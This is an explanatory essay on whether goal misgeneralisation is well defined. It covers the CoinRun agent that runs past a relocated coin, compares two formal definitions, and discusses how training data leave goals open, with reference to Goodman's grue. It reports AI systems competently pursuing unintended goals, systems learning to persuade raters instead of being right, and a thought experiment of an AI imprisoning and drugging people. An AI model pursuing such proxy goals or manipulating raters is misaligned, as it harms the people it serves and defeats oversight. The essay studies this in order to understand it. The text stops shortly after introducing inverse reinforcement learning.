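# Is goal misgeneralisation well defined when training data leave the intended goal open?

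## What goal misgeneralisation is, and what it would take to define it well

In AI safety research, goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in situations unlike those in its training, but its competence serves a goal other than the one its designers intended. The standard example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end, often going straight past the coin.

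Everyone agrees on what the agent did, but they disagree about whether "it learned the wrong goal" is a fact about the agent or a mixture of a fact about its behaviour, the designers' disappointment and an observer's guess.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorising one layout. The agent starts on the left, receives only the pixels of the screen, and has to get past obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to make actions that lead to reward more likely. They then tested it on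 levels where the coin lay in a random spot that the agent could reach.

Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes or actions during training, which in this example gives 10 points for the coin. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the system meets in training and how often each occurs. Here it consists of levels of many shapes, all with the coin at the far right. Moving the coin is a *distribution shift*. "Get the coin" is the *intended goal*, and "get to the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*, which coincides with the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. A system's *behavioural objective* is the goal it appears to optimise, judging from what it does.

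Langosco and colleagues write that at test time the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", but their results support a slightly weaker claim. An agent blind to coins would still bump into some by accident, so they worked out how often such an agent would miss the coin and reach the end. The real agent did so less often, so the coin apparently still had some effect on where it went. "Move right" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of its behaviour.

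### Two failures that look similar

A policy can also fail under distribution shift because it no longer acts competently, which is called *capability misgeneralisation*. In CoinRun, for example, the agent dies or gets stuck. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure by changing the contrast of the image that the agent receives.

Keeping the two apart matters in practice because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned model of which outcomes are worth reaching. Improving the world model helps if the policy's plans fail because it predicts the world badly. If its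 model of which outcomes are worth reaching is skewed, a better world model can make matters worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong end. This argument applies straightforwardly to a system built from two such models, but the CoinRun network contains no explicit planner of this kind, so attributing a "goal" to it needs some other support.

*Misspecification* is a flaw in the reward or feedback that lets undesired behaviour score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems were trained on people's ratings of their answers. The systems learned to persuade the raters, but their answers were right no more often than before. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the undesired behaviour scores badly, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and gets no reward. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent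 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count the CoinRun reward as correctly specified because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin. They also note that the two faults can occur together, when designers reward the wrong thing and the system then generalises badly from that.

### Where the term came from

Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of goal misgeneralisation back to at least 2016, before it had that name. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" between what a model was optimised for and what it appears to optimise. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, separated the robustness of a system's capabilities from the robustness of its alignment, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a similar distinction that year. Hubinger later called a failure of alignment robustness an "objective robustness failure", and the first public version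 of the CoinRun paper used that phrase. Rohin Shah, who advised the project, proposed "goal misgeneralization". The CoinRun team adopted his term in the version they published in 2022, to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to keep the field from having two names for one phenomenon. In October 2022, Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system may pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct.

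Much of the early discussion concerned *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained model itself runs an optimisation process towards an objective of its own. Langosco and colleagues chose the term "goal misgeneralisation" partly to avoid relying on any notion of optimisation and to assume less about what goes on inside the network. They state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation. This motive bears directly on whether the term is well defined, because the term still contains the word "goal", which many readers take to mean something inside the network.

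### Three claims, three objections

Anyone who says that the CoinRun agent misgeneralised its goal makes three claims at once:

1. There is a goal that the designers intended, namely to get the coin.
2. The agent has a goal, or at least shows one in its behaviour.
3. The agent's goal differs from the intended one.

Critics of the appeal to an intended goal say that "mis" only reflects what the designer wanted. Every training level rewarded a run that ended at both the coin and the right-hand wall, so a policy that keeps running right has continued the pattern in one of the ways the data allow. One commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, complains that the word suggests some natural, correct generalisation from which the system has strayed. The commenter suggests "malgeneralization" instead, for an outcome that somebody merely did not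 like.

The post itself disputes the claim that the agent has a goal. Soares uses an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured primates that left many descendants, and some of their descendants invented condoms. On his account, these primates did not misgeneralise a concept of reproductive fitness, because they never had that concept. They had a mixture of other drives that happened to serve fitness in the old environment. A more radical version of the objection denies that there are even drives. Perhaps the CoinRun agent has only *heuristics*, learned responses to particular cues, such as jumping at a gap and otherwise pressing right. These work in training without representing any outcome to be reached.

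To show that the agent's goal differs from the intended one, an observer has to say something about what the agent's goal is, and the objection is that naming this goal is a matter of interpretation. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives could explain the runs, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall. They say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists, but they also tested the agent with a wall it could pass through, and the result favoured "move right".

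They raise a larger doubt in their introduction, where they suggest that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". If so, a critic could say that the agent still has the coin as its goal but can no longer spot it, which would make this a failure of capability. The recordings of the runs fit that description as well. But we can show that two goals differ without naming both exactly. If tests established that the agent detects a displaced coin and runs past it anyway, they would rule out "get the coin", even if they left open whether the goal is "move right" or "move to the wall".

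### What "well defined" could demand

Whether goal misgeneralisation is well defined depends on how much we require of a definition. The strictest requirement is that it settle every case. Such a definition would classify every policy, in every new situation, as having misgeneralised a goal or not, just as every house number is either even or odd. The formal definition in the CoinRun paper aims in this direction by comparing two probabilities, but it also requires the reward at test time to be "low", without setting a threshold.

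A more modest demand is that a definition give a verdict once someone names a reference point. "Left of" meets this demand, since a lamp can be to the left of a sofa for a person at the door and to the right of it for a person at the window. The phrase is still meaningful, and whether it applies is not a matter of taste, because we can settle it by asking where the speaker is standing.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely fits this pattern. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then placed it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent had to follow either colour or shape, and it went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. If they had wanted an agent that fetches yellow things, the same runs would have been a success. The verdict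 therefore depends on the intention, but once the intention is on record, two observers who watch the runs should agree.

Papers differ in which goal they measure misgeneralisation against. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the designer's intended goal, while *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds its formal definition around the objective used in training. The choice makes no difference in CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

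The choice of reference point does matter in a thought experiment from Soares. An AI that cares about "making people happy" tells jokes and buys flowers during training. Once it is more powerful, it puts each human in a separate cell and pumps them full of opiates. The AI has generalised terribly relative to what its designers wanted. One commenter replies that this is misspecification, not goal misgeneralisation, because an agent rewarded for making humans happy is still doing fine on its training objective. This reply assumes that the reward would count drugged prisoners as happy, and another commenter thinks a good deal depends on whether they are. These verdicts can conflict even when people agree on what the AI did, but that isn't a problem for a definition that specifies its reference point.

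The weakest standard worth considering for a well-defined term is that it has clear cases, even if its boundaries are vague. "Traffic jam" meets this standard because four hundred stationary cars on a motorway clearly are one and an empty road clearly is not, even though drivers can disagree about a slow stretch.

Goal misgeneralisation has borderline cases. In a maze game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. This looks like competent pursuit of a proxy. But occasionally the agent also spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. One could describe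 that as pursuing keys or as incompetence, and it is not obvious that the choice matters.

Such a case also does not refute the larger claim that goal misgeneralisation is "a natural category" because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. That claim requires only that the central cases be clear. A term can also have borderline cases and still need a reference point. "Left of" needs one, and it is unclear whether the term applies when a lamp is almost directly behind the sofa.

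### Missing facts and hidden facts

Some complaints about the term are not about its definition. "We cannot tell whether this is goal misgeneralisation" can mean that there is an answer we don't know, just as there is a definite number of herring in the North Sea this morning, although nobody knows it. It can also mean that the term is not defined well enough for there to be an answer, just as no survey could establish whether the North Sea is angry this morning.

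Langosco and colleagues admit that their formal definition quickly becomes intractable to compute in large and complex environments. Similarly, a researcher may not yet be able to say whether the CoinRun network detects a displaced coin. In both cases there is an answer, and it depends on how the trained network works, even if nobody has the tools to find it.

The maze with the yellow gem could present the other kind of problem. Suppose the designers had never considered a maze with both a yellow gem and a red line, and nothing they had said, written or planned settled which they would have preferred. Examining the network could not then show whether the agent made a mistake, because there would be no fact about which one the designers preferred.

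The claim that the agent has a goal is harder to classify. Soares treats a goal as something represented inside the agent, so there is a fact about whether the agent has one, even if it is hard to establish. A commenter who defends the term against him uses "goal" to mean something an observer ascribes to a system in order to model its behaviour accurately, which doesn't require looking inside the network. But several goals may model the training behaviour equally well, and the commenter lists three for CoinRun: getting the coin, getting to the right, and maximising the reward.

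## The two published definitions, step by step

Two papers from 2022 each define goal misgeneralisation, in which a competent system has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, look at which tasks a model does well and which it could quickly learn to do well. Both definitions are based on behaviour, so applying them doesn't require looking inside the network.

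### Agents, devices and low reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent trained on a reward function $R$ scores badly in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function $R'$. The "appears to optimise" condition is hard to apply, since almost any sequence of moves could serve some purpose.

They make the phrase precise with a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The method formalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. Describing a system as an *agent* means giving the function it optimises, while describing it as a *device* means giving its rule from inputs to outputs directly. Any system can be described either way, and the method compares how well each description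 predicts its behaviour.

Let $\tau$ stand for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The *agent mixture* is the probability of that trajectory if the system has some goal and we do not know which:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R\in\mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate goals, each written as a reward function $R$. The term $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is a *prior*, which means how plausible the goal $R$ is before anyone has watched the system. The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that a system pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory. We multiply the two for every candidate goal and add up the results. The *device mixture* does the same for rules:

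$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d\in\Pi} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$$

Now $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ is the prior plausibility of the rule $d$, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$ is the probability of the trajectory $\tau$ when $d$ runs in the environment.

That last probability follows from the rule. To get the corresponding probability for agents, we have to decide how reliably a system pursues its goal. One popular choice makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Another is to train a system on $R$ and see which trajectories it produces. This would be closer to how real agents come about, but Langosco and colleagues say it is intractable in practice.

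A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation, on their Definition 2.1, if two conditions hold in the new environment:

1. The test reward is low.
2. On average over the trajectories that the policy produces, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals, with $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)$ proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. An observer can use this ranking to name the most likely proxy, but the definition does not require it.

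The formal conditions are weaker than the verbal definition. They do not include a second reward function $R'$ that differs from $R$, and they do not require the policy to have done well in training. Under these conditions, low test reward alone is enough to conclude that the goal is wrong, which is a problem in some of the cases below.

### The gridworld numbers

Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures in a single environment, a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the system can move up, down, left or right. They did not train any networks for this test. Instead, they generated trajectories to imitate four kinds of behaviour:

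- In the training situation, the system takes the shortest path from a random start to a fixed goal square.
- In goal misgeneralisation, it takes the shortest path to that same square after the true goal has moved.
- A robust policy takes the shortest path to the true goal wherever it is.
- In a capability failure, it wanders at random for 50 steps, and reaches the goal only if it happens to cross a route it has memorised.

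The candidate goals were all the accessible squares, plus the true goal of each run, and all were equally plausible. The devices were much more limited, because each registered only whether the next square in the direction of its last move was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and followed a rule that gave a move for each case. All such rules were also equally plausible.

The table gives the results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means that the mixture predicted the runs better.

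| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training situation | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising policy the gap is 15.9, which means, with natural logarithms, that the agent mixture gave the behaviour about eight million times the probability that the device mixture did. For the capability failure the gap is only 3, and it favours the device mixture. The reported probability of 0.0674 corresponds to odds of about fourteen to one against the policy being an agent.

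Guessing each of 50 moves uniformly at random among four directions would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture, at 69, therefore predicted the wandering about as well as random guessing, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. So "device" here means only that supposing a goal did not help predict the moves. This result fits a policy that has stopped working, but it is no evidence that the policy follows some other rule.

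The rows for the robust policy and the misgeneralising policy are nearly alike, because both policies head efficiently for a square. We can therefore distinguish the two policies only by the reward, not by the mixtures.

The gridworld test shows that the formula gives the expected answer on clean examples, but not what it would give for the CoinRun network. Langosco and colleagues classified that network's failures by counting outcomes. If the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, they counted goal misgeneralisation, and if it died or got stuck, they counted a capability failure. Besides the intractable computation, they acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that systems made up of several agents do not fit naturally into a division between agents and devices.

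The choice of prior is a more serious problem than computation. More computing power might make larger environments tractable, but it would not determine which priors to use. If the device prior gave a good deal of weight to the rule "press right, and jump at gaps", the device mixture would predict the CoinRun runs very well, and the agent might be classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the prior, calling their definition of agency "relative" and the probability it yields "subjective".

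### Goals as tasks done well

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems outside reinforcement learning, such as image classifiers, so they wrote it in terms of tasks and settings. A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, compared with the effort of teaching the task from scratch. Tuning could mean finding a better prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. They call the definition provisional and hope somebody will find a better one.

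A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if the model already does the corresponding task well there, with no tuning. Every such goal is therefore also a capability of the model. A *train goal* is a goal consistent with the model's behaviour in the training setting, and a *test goal* is one consistent with its behaviour in the test setting. The model need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once.

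Goal misgeneralisation occurs if three conditions hold in the test setting:

1. The model's capabilities include those necessary to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The intended goal, for the purposes of this definition, is the one that the training score expresses.

Shah and colleagues work through a toy example in which every term has a definite value. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it her two past bookings. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night, then books the flight with the highest score. In both past bookings, Alice chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5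 and 2. These reproduce both bookings because the heavy penalty for stops determines both choices. But they also give higher scores to expensive flights and night flights, and next time the assistant books the worst flight on offer by Alice's standards.

Shah and colleagues call what counts as quick tuning "a thorny question" and simply assume that here it means changing the three weights by hand. On that assumption, the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants, since somebody only has to enter her weights. It is also capable of always choosing the most expensive flight, but not of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that records them.

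Both sets of weights are train goals, but only one of them, the assistant's own, is also a test goal, so this is goal misgeneralisation. The test behaviour also fits countless other sets of weights, such as 0.999, −5 and 2, but the definition requires only that it fit some goal other than the intended one.

### What the definitions leave to choice

Someone must make several decisions before using either definition to classify a policy. The definition from Langosco and colleagues requires deciding what counts as low reward, which priors to use over goals and devices, and how reliably a system with a goal pursues it. The definition from Shah and colleagues requires deciding how well a model must do a task, how much tuning counts as quick, and which tasks count as goals.

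The reward threshold is easy to set in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The reward of an agent that cannot see the coin is a natural benchmark, and any reward at or near it is clearly low.

Another of their experiments has a less clear result. In a game called Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes the agent often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. It still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. Because it did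 collect some apples, Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. Whether the agent counts as still pursuing the intended goal depends on how many apples it must collect to qualify.

The tuning budget has similar borderline cases. Some models will learn the intended task in a hundredth of the time it would take from scratch and some in nine tenths of the time, but only the few that take about half the time give much cause for dispute.

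Vagueness about reward and tuning leaves the clear cases clear, but a bad choice of priors or of the class of tasks can make the verdicts on all of them unreliable. If "produce exactly these outputs" counts as a task, then every model does some task perfectly and the third condition rules nothing out. Shah and colleagues say that their own examples should involve a "non-trivial task", but they do not say what makes a task trivial, and the phrase is not part of the definition. The choice of priors in the other definition matters just as much, since it can reverse the verdict on a central case like CoinRun.

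### Cases on which they disagree

Suppose the coin in CoinRun's test levels lies at the bottom of a pool. The controls work differently under water and the agent has never swum, so teaching it to dive would take about as long as training a new agent. It runs to the right-hand wall as usual. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the reward is low and the agent is clearly heading somewhere. Shah and colleagues deliberately restrict their definition to models that are capable of pursuing the intended goal. This agent can't dive for the coin, so they would call its failure one of capability.

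A different agent in the same level supports the decision to include a capability condition. This agent runs to the point on the edge of the pool nearest the coin and stays there. The obvious explanation is that it is trying to reach the coin but cannot swim. However, its reward is low, and the hypothesis that its goal is to stand at that spot predicts its runs very well, so it meets both formal conditions in Definition 2.1. Those two conditions alone would wrongly classify its behaviour as goal misgeneralisation, and the capability condition prevents this.

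The condition has a drawback, however. The agent that runs to the wall has two faults: it cannot dive, and it would not dive even if it could. Under the definition from Shah and colleagues, only the missing skill counts for now. If further training taught it to swim and it still ran to the wall, it would then count as misgeneralising its goal, although its behaviour had not changed. Someone worried about what a system will do with new skills would want to know about the second fault earlier.

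The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy is in an empty room and should fetch cheese from the upper right-hand corner. It moves up unless a wall is directly ahead in the direction of its last move, in which case it moves right. This takes it to the corner from any starting point. If the cheese is moved, the policy still ends up in the corner and usually misses the cheese.

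Devices in the gridworld test have four possible moves for each of four kinds of square, so they can follow only 256 rules. This policy follows one of them, which is why the device mixture predicts its runs well. The agent mixture predicts them less well, because a system heading for the corner could take many equally short routes and would not keep bumping into the top wall. Langosco and colleagues' definition therefore classes the policy as a device that has not misgeneralised a goal. But the policy reaches the corner every time, so "reach the corner" is a test goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. If a little extra training would teach it to fetch the cheese, their definition counts its behaviour as goal misgeneralisation.

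The two answers differ on what it takes to have a goal, and neither is obviously mistaken. Langosco and colleagues ask whether a goal explains the moves better than a rule does, while Shah and colleagues ask only whether the policy does some other task well.

### Rulers and tumours

In these games, competence without the right goal is fairly easy to picture. The CoinRun agent jumps gaps and dodges enemies, and it would need the same skills to fetch the coin. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities in reinforcement learning correspond roughly to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding the reward. They think the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns to give the right answer to each input and doesn't carry out a course of action.

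Shah and colleagues apply their definition there anyway. One of their examples is a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Its developers, Narla and colleagues, noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Shah and colleagues suggest that the intended goal was to detect tumours and that the test goal is to detect rulers.

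Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses the same classifier to show how a wrong goal can turn into a lost capability. A system that relies on rulers will fail to predict malignancy competently once the pictures are more varied. Its answers fit the description of a good ruler detector as well as that of a bad tumour detector, and it has no separate behaviour, such as jumping or dodging, to show that it still works. Hadshar also quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, saying that the two kinds of failure can be hard to distinguish.

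The definition from Shah and colleagues at least suggests an experiment. A researcher could train the classifier a little further on a small set of photographs in which rulers appear equally often beside benign and malignant lesions. If it soon detects tumours well, it was already capable of the intended task, and the first condition holds. If it needs nearly as many photographs as a new classifier would, it has a capability failure. Their entry for this example doesn't settle which is the case, because the only capability it lists is "image feature detection", which every working image classifier has, including one that could never learn to recognise a tumour.

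The experiment would still not show whether the third condition is met. Narla and colleagues noticed that rulers made a verdict of malignancy more likely, but a classifier can be influenced by rulers without detecting them well. A cleaner example is the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It labelled a picture "wolf" if there was snow in it and "husky" if there was not, regardless of other features, so it does detect snow well. Adding the tuning experiment would give us a clear case of goal misgeneralisation outside reinforcement learning, at least for anyone willing to call detecting snow a goal.

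So the distinction between goal and capability still applies outside reinforcement learning, but an observer can no longer draw it by watching the system perform. The observer has to tune the system and see what changes, and the result depends on how much tuning is allowed.

Even within reinforcement learning, the line between goals and capabilities need not match a division inside the system. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this split a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint, then considers agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate which of them they can reach. An agent that wrongly estimates that it can reach a target has misjudged its own abilities, which is a capability failure. But the same error leads it to favour bad targets, which looks like a goal failure. Correcting the estimates reduces both kinds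 of failure. The two kinds are still different, but they can share a cause, so diagnosing one does not point to a separate cause.

### Looser wording and later revisions

Most writers who use the term use neither definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explicitly draws the distinction informally, describing goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". The term "high-level" usefully excludes tasks such as producing one particular list of outputs, but it is unclear whether detecting rulers is high-level. The wording does not require that the policy could have achieved the intended goal, so the agent that ignores the pool and runs to the wall would count, as it does for Langosco and colleagues.

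*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) takes its definition from Langosco and colleagues but leaves out the mixtures. It keeps the high training reward and the different goal, both of which are missing from Langosco and colleagues' formal conditions. This is the better version for most practical purposes, although it leaves "appears to be optimizing" unexplained.

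Recent overviews define the term even more loosely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an AI misgeneralises when it "learns a goal" that seems right in training but proves wrong in deployment. This assumes that the system has learned a goal, which both 2022 definitions were worded to avoid requiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model that draws "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. A model could do that and then act incompetently, so the phrase alone also covers capability failures, although the report illustrates it with the agent that runs past the coin.

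Two technical papers go further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* supplies a mathematical threshold, though not a replacement definition. It measures failure by *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy. A level distinguishes the proxy from the true goal if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a chosen amount $C$ short on the true goal. If such levels make up a share $\beta$ of those in deployment, the misgeneralising policy in the paper's first theorem is optimal for the proxy but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible result on the true goal. For example, if returns range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45.

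Measuring regret instead of low reward avoids counting failures that no policy could have prevented. Suppose the coin is sealed inside solid rock, where it can't be reached. An agent that runs to the wall earns nothing and acts purposefully, so it satisfies Definition 2.1. But its regret is zero because no policy could have done better, and it would be odd to blame its goal for the result. When the coin is in the pool, a policy that could swim would fetch it, so an agent that runs to the wall has high regret, but the question about its missing ability to swim remains.

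*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does contain a new formal definition. An agent misgeneralises its goal on a new set of situations if it meets two conditions:

1. In every training distribution, its policy is optimal for the training objective $U$.
2. In the new situations, its policies are optimal for some other objective $\tilde{U}$ but very suboptimal for $U$.

This definition formally requires good performance in training and a second objective, and it needs no priors. Like the regret-based approach, it compares the agent with the best available policy, so the agent that cannot reach the sealed coin does not count as failing. It omits Shah and colleagues' condition that the system must be capable of the intended task, and it still sets no numerical threshold for "very suboptimal".

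The standard example of goal misgeneralisation fails the definition's optimality requirement. The CoinRun agent sometimes dies on the way to the wall, so it is not strictly optimal for reaching the end of the level. Allowing small errors would solve this.

In another respect the definition is too permissive. It places no restriction on $\tilde{U}$, so $\tilde{U}$ could give every outcome the same score. Every policy is optimal for such an objective, so an agent that did perfectly in training and then broke would count as having misgeneralised its goal. The paper's lemma about when misgeneralisation can occur covers only objectives for which, in some situation, every optimal policy is very suboptimal for $U$. Adding that restriction to the definition would exclude the constant objective, but not one made up to reward whatever the agent does.

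## How training data leave the goal open

Some ordinary goals fit the training data exactly as well as the intended one. In CoinRun, the agent would have received the same rewards in every training level if the points had been for reaching the end wall. Such goals are harder to dismiss than an objective that someone makes up afterwards to reward whatever the agent did.

People who say that training data leave the goal open could mean any of three things:

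1. The data do not settle which goal the designers intended.
2. The data do not settle which policy training will produce.
3. The policy's behaviour does not settle which goal an observer should attribute to it.

All three are true of CoinRun. Someone who saw only the training levels could not tell whether the designers cared about the coin or the wall. An engineer who knew they cared about the coin still could not deduce from the levels what kind of agent training would produce. *Goal Misgeneralization* explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently at test time. Which one results depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the network's random starting values. And a researcher with the finished agent could not learn what it was heading for by watching it complete ordinary levels.

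However, different evidence would settle what the designers intended and what the agent learned. A designer could make the intention clear by writing down "get the coin, wherever it is", but training on the same levels would still produce the same kind of agent. Watching how the agent responds when the coin is moved reveals a good deal about what it learned, but not what the designers wanted.

### Goals that agree throughout training

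Let $R$ be the reward function used in training, and let $(s,a,s')$ stand for one step of a game: a situation, an action and the situation that results. The reward functions that agree with $R$ on everything met in training form the set

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}=\{R' : R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')\ \text{for every step met in training}\}$$

This set contains $R$ and every other function that matches $R$ on those steps, whatever scores it gives the rest. Nobody could tell these functions apart using only the training rewards.

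Langosco and colleagues define the reward function $R$ over all valid states and actions, not only those that occur in training. The CoinRun program awards 10 points for touching a coin on the far left, even if no training level has a coin there. So the reward function specifies the reward for touching a coin in a new position, although the rewards recorded in training do not.

The set of goals that fit the training data can be large. Suppose a situation has $k$ yes-or-no features, and in training they are always all present or all absent. Training then contains only two of the $2^k$ possible combinations. Each of the others could either score or not, so there are $2^{2^k-2}$ ways to score them.

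For CoinRun, let the three features be whether the agent has reached the coin, the end wall and the right-hand edge. In training, the agent is rewarded when it has reached all three and not when it has reached none. That leaves six of the eight combinations open, and there are $2^6 = 64$ ways to decide which of them are rewarded. One of the 64 rewards reaching the coin regardless of the other two features, and another does the same for the wall. Adding a fourth feature, such as whether the agent has reached a flag beside the coin, would raise the number to 16,384, and a fifth would raise it to more than a billion.

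More levels of the same kind do not reduce this number, which is 64 after the first success and still 64 after 100,000 levels. It falls only when training includes a new combination. Each one halves it, so including all six would reduce it to one.

### Emeralds and walls

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about scientific evidence by inventing a colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry, a thing is *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But an emerald first examined after $t$ would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

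Goodman's riddle shows that data alone do not favour one way of continuing a pattern over another. There can still be a fact about the colour of the next emerald. If it is green, anyone who predicted blue was wrong, even though every earlier observation fitted the prediction.

A rule to generalise only with simple words that don't mention a particular time would exclude "grue" only if we start from a language like ours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so our word would look contrived to them. W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds instead. Green emeralds resemble one another in a way that grue ones do not, so we can reasonably expect more green ones.

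Suppose some such reply works. In CoinRun we might discard any way of scoring in which an extra feature lowers the score, such as one that rewards a coin in the open but not a coin beside a wall. That leaves only 18 of the 64. The 18 still include "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "reach the right-hand edge", because none of them is contrived.

CoinRun is closer to a different problem, which Goodman called the "constant companionship difficulty". He raised it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to recover qualities such as colours from the similarities between experiences. Carnap's method groups items that all resemble one another. Suppose that some items have several colours, and that green appears only on items that also have black. All the green items then fall into the larger group of black ones, and green is never identified as a separate colour. Green and black are both ordinary colours,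 so banning odd words would not help.

A preference for simplicity can favour the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they may depend on simpler features or offer more frequent reward. What counts as simple also depends on the network. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line generalised by colour rather than shape, although both predicted reward perfectly in training.

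### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why behaviour in a single environment cannot determine the reward function.

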